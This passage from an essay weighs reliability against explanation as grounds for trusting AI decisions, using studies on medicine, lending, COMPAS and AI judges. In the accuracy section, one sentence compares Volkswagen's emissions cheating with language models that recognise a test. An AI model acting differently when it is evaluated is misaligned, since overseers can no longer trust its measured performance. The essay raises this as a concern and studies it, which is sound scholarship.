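Computational reliabilism is the view that people can trust a result because the process behind it is reliable. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the model, so nobody has to follow the model's calculation. In work on computer simulations, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek listed four sources of such evidence: tests of the software and its results, checks that the results still hold when the assumptions change slightly, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

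This objection to transparency is strong against a heat map laid over a scan, since some saliency maps barely depend on the model. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which can be checked by running the model again. It doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program to explain them.

Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief in a result is "necessary but not sufficient" for a doctor to act on it. Suppose a reliable model gives a patient an 80% chance of living longer with chemotherapy. She may still prefer a few good months at home, and the model's reliability doesn't determine which she should choose. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They also discussed the difference between believing a result and being justified in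 acting on it.

### Are people any less opaque?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A hiring committee may say that a candidate's references were weak, but nobody asks how the members' brains produced the decision. The reasons people give also may not be the real ones.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment that philosophers often cite on this point. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and gave sincere reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

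Zerilli therefore proposes that an explanation of a machine's decision is good enough if it helps people predict the machine's outputs at least as well as human reasons help them predict human decisions. This modest standard is attractive because it is measurable, but some post-hoc explanations might not meet it.

Peters calls this line of thought the equal opacity argument. He accepts that people often invent their reasons, but he thinks the argument overlooks that people tend to commit themselves to the reasons they give, and then think and act in ways that fit them. Giving a reason therefore makes it a better guide to how the person will behave. Peters claims only that this happens sometimes, and that when it does, human decisions are more transparent than a machine's.

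Suppose a bank employee tells an applicant that he refused her because of a missed payment. He may be wrong about his own motives, but he now has some reason to refuse the next person with a missed payment, or at least to explain why he treats that person differently. When LIME attributes a refusal to a missed payment, the model's weights don't change. The invented lender's model would still give a loan to the next applicant if his only problem was a missed payment. Anyone who took the explanation as a commitment would be misled, and Peters sees this danger in making software give reasons as people do.

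A fixed model is consistent without self-control. An organisation can also supply the commitment that its software lacks, by checking new decisions against the reasons it gave for earlier ones and changing the model when they conflict. Peters compares only one person with one AI system, so his argument doesn't count against that arrangement. But reasons do very little to regulate later decisions when the person giving them didn't make the original decision. If the allegations against Earnest are true, its employees picked reasons from a menu, and their choices had no effect on the next applicant's score.

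### Planning a life around a rule

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* starts from the premise that people dealing with powerful institutions need to be able to represent their own interests, an ability she calls informed self-advocacy. Someone who knows the rules can decide how to act under them, and someone harmed by a mistake can identify it and ask for a correction.

A defender of reliability might answer that a second system could check every decision, so people would not have to find the mistakes themselves. Vaassen (2022) addresses this reply in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* with an imagined program called GOV-1, which selects candidates for government jobs using a questionnaire that all applicants fill in. No person or machine could select better candidates. Applicants can demand a review by a different system, the government answers for mistakes, and the public trusts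 it. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers to the questionnaire.

A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to spend a year abroad, improve her grades or stay in the student union. She also can't weigh that ambition against having a family or learning the sitar. Vaassen argues that this undermines her autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life according to her own goals, even if GOV-1 never makes a mistake. It also makes her less responsible for the result, because she had no reliable way to bring it about.

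The refused applicant was in the same position. If she had known the rule before she applied in March, she could have waited until July and got the money, because her stay would no longer have counted as short. An explanation after the refusal came too late for her to do this. Vaassen stresses that people often need to know in advance what would count for or against them.

His argument applies to human decision-makers too, since a secretive committee would be just as bad as an opaque machine. On his account, people need to know the patterns that hold across most cases, for example that nearly everyone without a degree is rejected. They don't need to understand a network's internals. He points out that a true report about which numbered nodes were active would be useless to an applicant. So would a pattern that hardly ever matters, such as a Twitter handle without digits raising one narrow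 group's chances by 0.02%.

By this argument, a lender that keeps retraining its model would have to keep the main rules fairly stable, or give notice of changes, to protect the applicant's ability to plan. Otherwise, if the lender replaced its model in May, she could follow the explanation perfectly and find in July that the rule had changed.

### What better accuracy can answer

Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, separates three complaints about opacity. Opaque decisions may be inferior, meaning worse than they would have been under scrutiny. They may be impermissible, because they rely on something like race or sex. Or they may be illegitimate, because how an official reaches a decision matters as much as the decision itself.

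Accuracy directly answers the complaint about inferior decisions, provided that someone can measure it honestly. Chesterman gives the example of Volkswagen, which deceived regulators who looked only at test results by writing software that made its cars look cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road. Language models that recognise a test raise a similar worry. People may also have reasons other than accuracy for using a tool. In a survey Chesterman cites, many Canadian lawyers and judges did not consider risk scores especially reliable, but liked them partly because the scores made them less likely to be blamed for what followed.

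Greater accuracy can't justify an impermissible decision, and trying to achieve it may even lead to one. If women repaid loans more often than men, a model that used sex would predict better. Language models can also respond to such traits without being instructed to. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes a study with more than 43,000 simulated decisions, including how much to lend a small business owner. The amounts differed with age, religion and sometimes gender even when everything else about the person was identical. Different models often produced different judgments of the same person. The researchers found these differences by varying the inputs, without explaining how the models worked.

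Indirect effects are harder to judge. Chesterman cites the news organisation ProPublica's finding that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled African Americans high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Critics accused ProPublica of oversimplifying. Such a gap can appear even when each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, such as 60% for defendants labelled high-risk and 20% for those labelled low-risk.

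| | Labelled high-risk | Did not reoffend | Of these, labelled high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| Group B | 25 | 70 | 10 (14%) |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get the worse label. A perfect predictor would remove this gap, but until one exists, somebody has to decide whether the gap is acceptable. Explaining one defendant's score won't answer that question either.

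Accuracy is mostly irrelevant when the complaint is about legitimacy. In common-law countries, the legal basis of a judgment binds lower courts, appeal courts look for errors in the reasons, and failing to give reasons can be a ground of appeal. A system that always gave the correct verdict but no reasons would leave lower courts with no legal basis to follow and appeal courts with no reasoning to check. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, make a related point about people outside court, who tend to see even a simple program as expressing the values of the institution that uses it. They want a justification for the outcome as well as an explanation of how the program produced it.

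### What explanations do to people

Both sides make claims about human behaviour that researchers can test. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a model with two inputs and others one with eight, and the researchers either showed or hid the model's formula. The models were otherwise equivalent, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

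People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them. The short formula is an excellent explanation by Zerilli's test, but seeing it made people worse at supervising the model.

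In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem with explanations of individual answers. Their participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

People whose cases a system decides, by contrast, usually have no second chance to correct it. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a 2026 study in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation.

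On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of the process, and to 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

The researchers conclude that explaining how a court uses AI can strengthen its perceived legitimacy. This is probably true, but the reported design can't show whether the extra trust was warranted. Participants had no way to check the explanation, and the release mentions no comparison between sound and faulty rulings. Two very different explanations could reduce appeals against a court's rulings by the same amount.

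| | Appeals against 80 correct rulings | Appeals against 20 wrong rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Explanation that reveals errors | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Measuring only the average intention to appeal doesn't distinguish the last two rows. Researchers would have to plant errors in some of the rulings and see whether the explanations helped people find them. Some evidence suggests that the explanations would merely reassure people. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested a program that recommended meals and found that explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

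Survey respondents who imagine losing a court case also have little to lose by trusting the court, unlike people with real cases. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that researchers often defined trust incompletely and didn't always include vulnerability, one of its main elements.

*Rejected by an AI?*, a 2025 experiment on job applications, has the same limits but compares AI with people. Respondents rated the fairness of a rejection by an AI at 1.86 without an explanation and 2.18 with one. For a rejection by a person, the ratings were 2.18 and 2.23. An explanation therefore raised the AI's rating to that of a person who gave none, but barely raised the person's. This fits Zerilli's suspicion that we more readily excuse humans than AI for not explaining their decisions.

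### A scan, a loan and a sentence

The case for reliability is strongest for a medical scan. The patient and the doctor both want the right diagnosis, and a biopsy or time will often show whether they got it. The patient can't prepare for a scan as she would for a job application, so Vaassen's argument has little force. She mainly needs to know how well the model works on people like her and who will check the result. A 2025 review by Blackman similarly argues against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

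Explanations could still help the doctor catch errors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. An ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with images showing what the model had relied on. A deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with the images. The explanations undid little of this damage, so a hospital would do better to find such a bias before installing the model.

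With the refused loan, the lender and the applicant no longer want the same thing. The lender profits from being right on average. If the score of 0.30 is perfectly accurate, 30 of every 100 people like the applicant would have repaid, and all 30 are refused under a policy that benefits the lender. The lender has good reason to use a reliable model, but its reliability doesn't give those 30 people much reason to accept the result. They need to know which facts counted so that they can correct any that are wrong and plan around the rest.

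The four possible scores would give the applicant everything Vaassen asks for, which is less than a full account of the model. If she also wants a justification for the extra penalty of 15 points, the lender should have to show that past borrowers with both marks did default more often. This is evidence about accuracy, so both sides of the debate want the same evidence for this purpose.

Criminal sentencing is the hardest case for the view that reliable prediction is enough. Eric Loomis, whose appeal led to the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, was arrested after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. The judge sentenced him to six years, citing the COMPAS assessment that he was "an individual who is at high risk to the community", as well as the seriousness of the crime and his history.

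Chesterman describes two objections that would apply even if the scores were excellent. The first is that the state should generally punish people for crimes they have committed, not for ones they might commit. The second is that applying a group's statistics to one person stereotypes him. Explaining the score would answer neither objection, though it might show the defendant that he had grounds to raise them. Chesterman accepts that the risk of reoffending can properly influence the choice among possible sentences, so a score might have a limited role. But the judge would still have to give reasons that justify the sentence without relying on the score.

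A language model that wrote its own judgment could give any number of reasons, but it is much less clear what it would mean to call such a judge accurate, since a hard case may have no agreed answer to check against. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports an experiment by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis that tested how often the stronger advocate wins, which is easier to measure. They took real appeal cases, had two AI models argue the opposing sides and asked a third to judge. Across 20 configurations, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and over 90% in the most lopsided contests. If the judge ignored the quality of the advocacy, the stronger advocate would presumably win about 50% of cases. Suttle thinks a judge should be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate usually wins.

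People seem to want an AI judge to be both consistent and empathetic, which may be hard to combine. In a 2025 survey experiment, *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, respondents found AI in court more acceptable if it always gave the same output for the same input, and also if it could understand the feelings and motives of the people involved. A model could be consistent in this way and still give a poor defendant a longer sentence because his lawyer had used a weaker AI. Its written reasons would probably cite the better argument, and an appeal court that read only those reasons might find nothing wrong.
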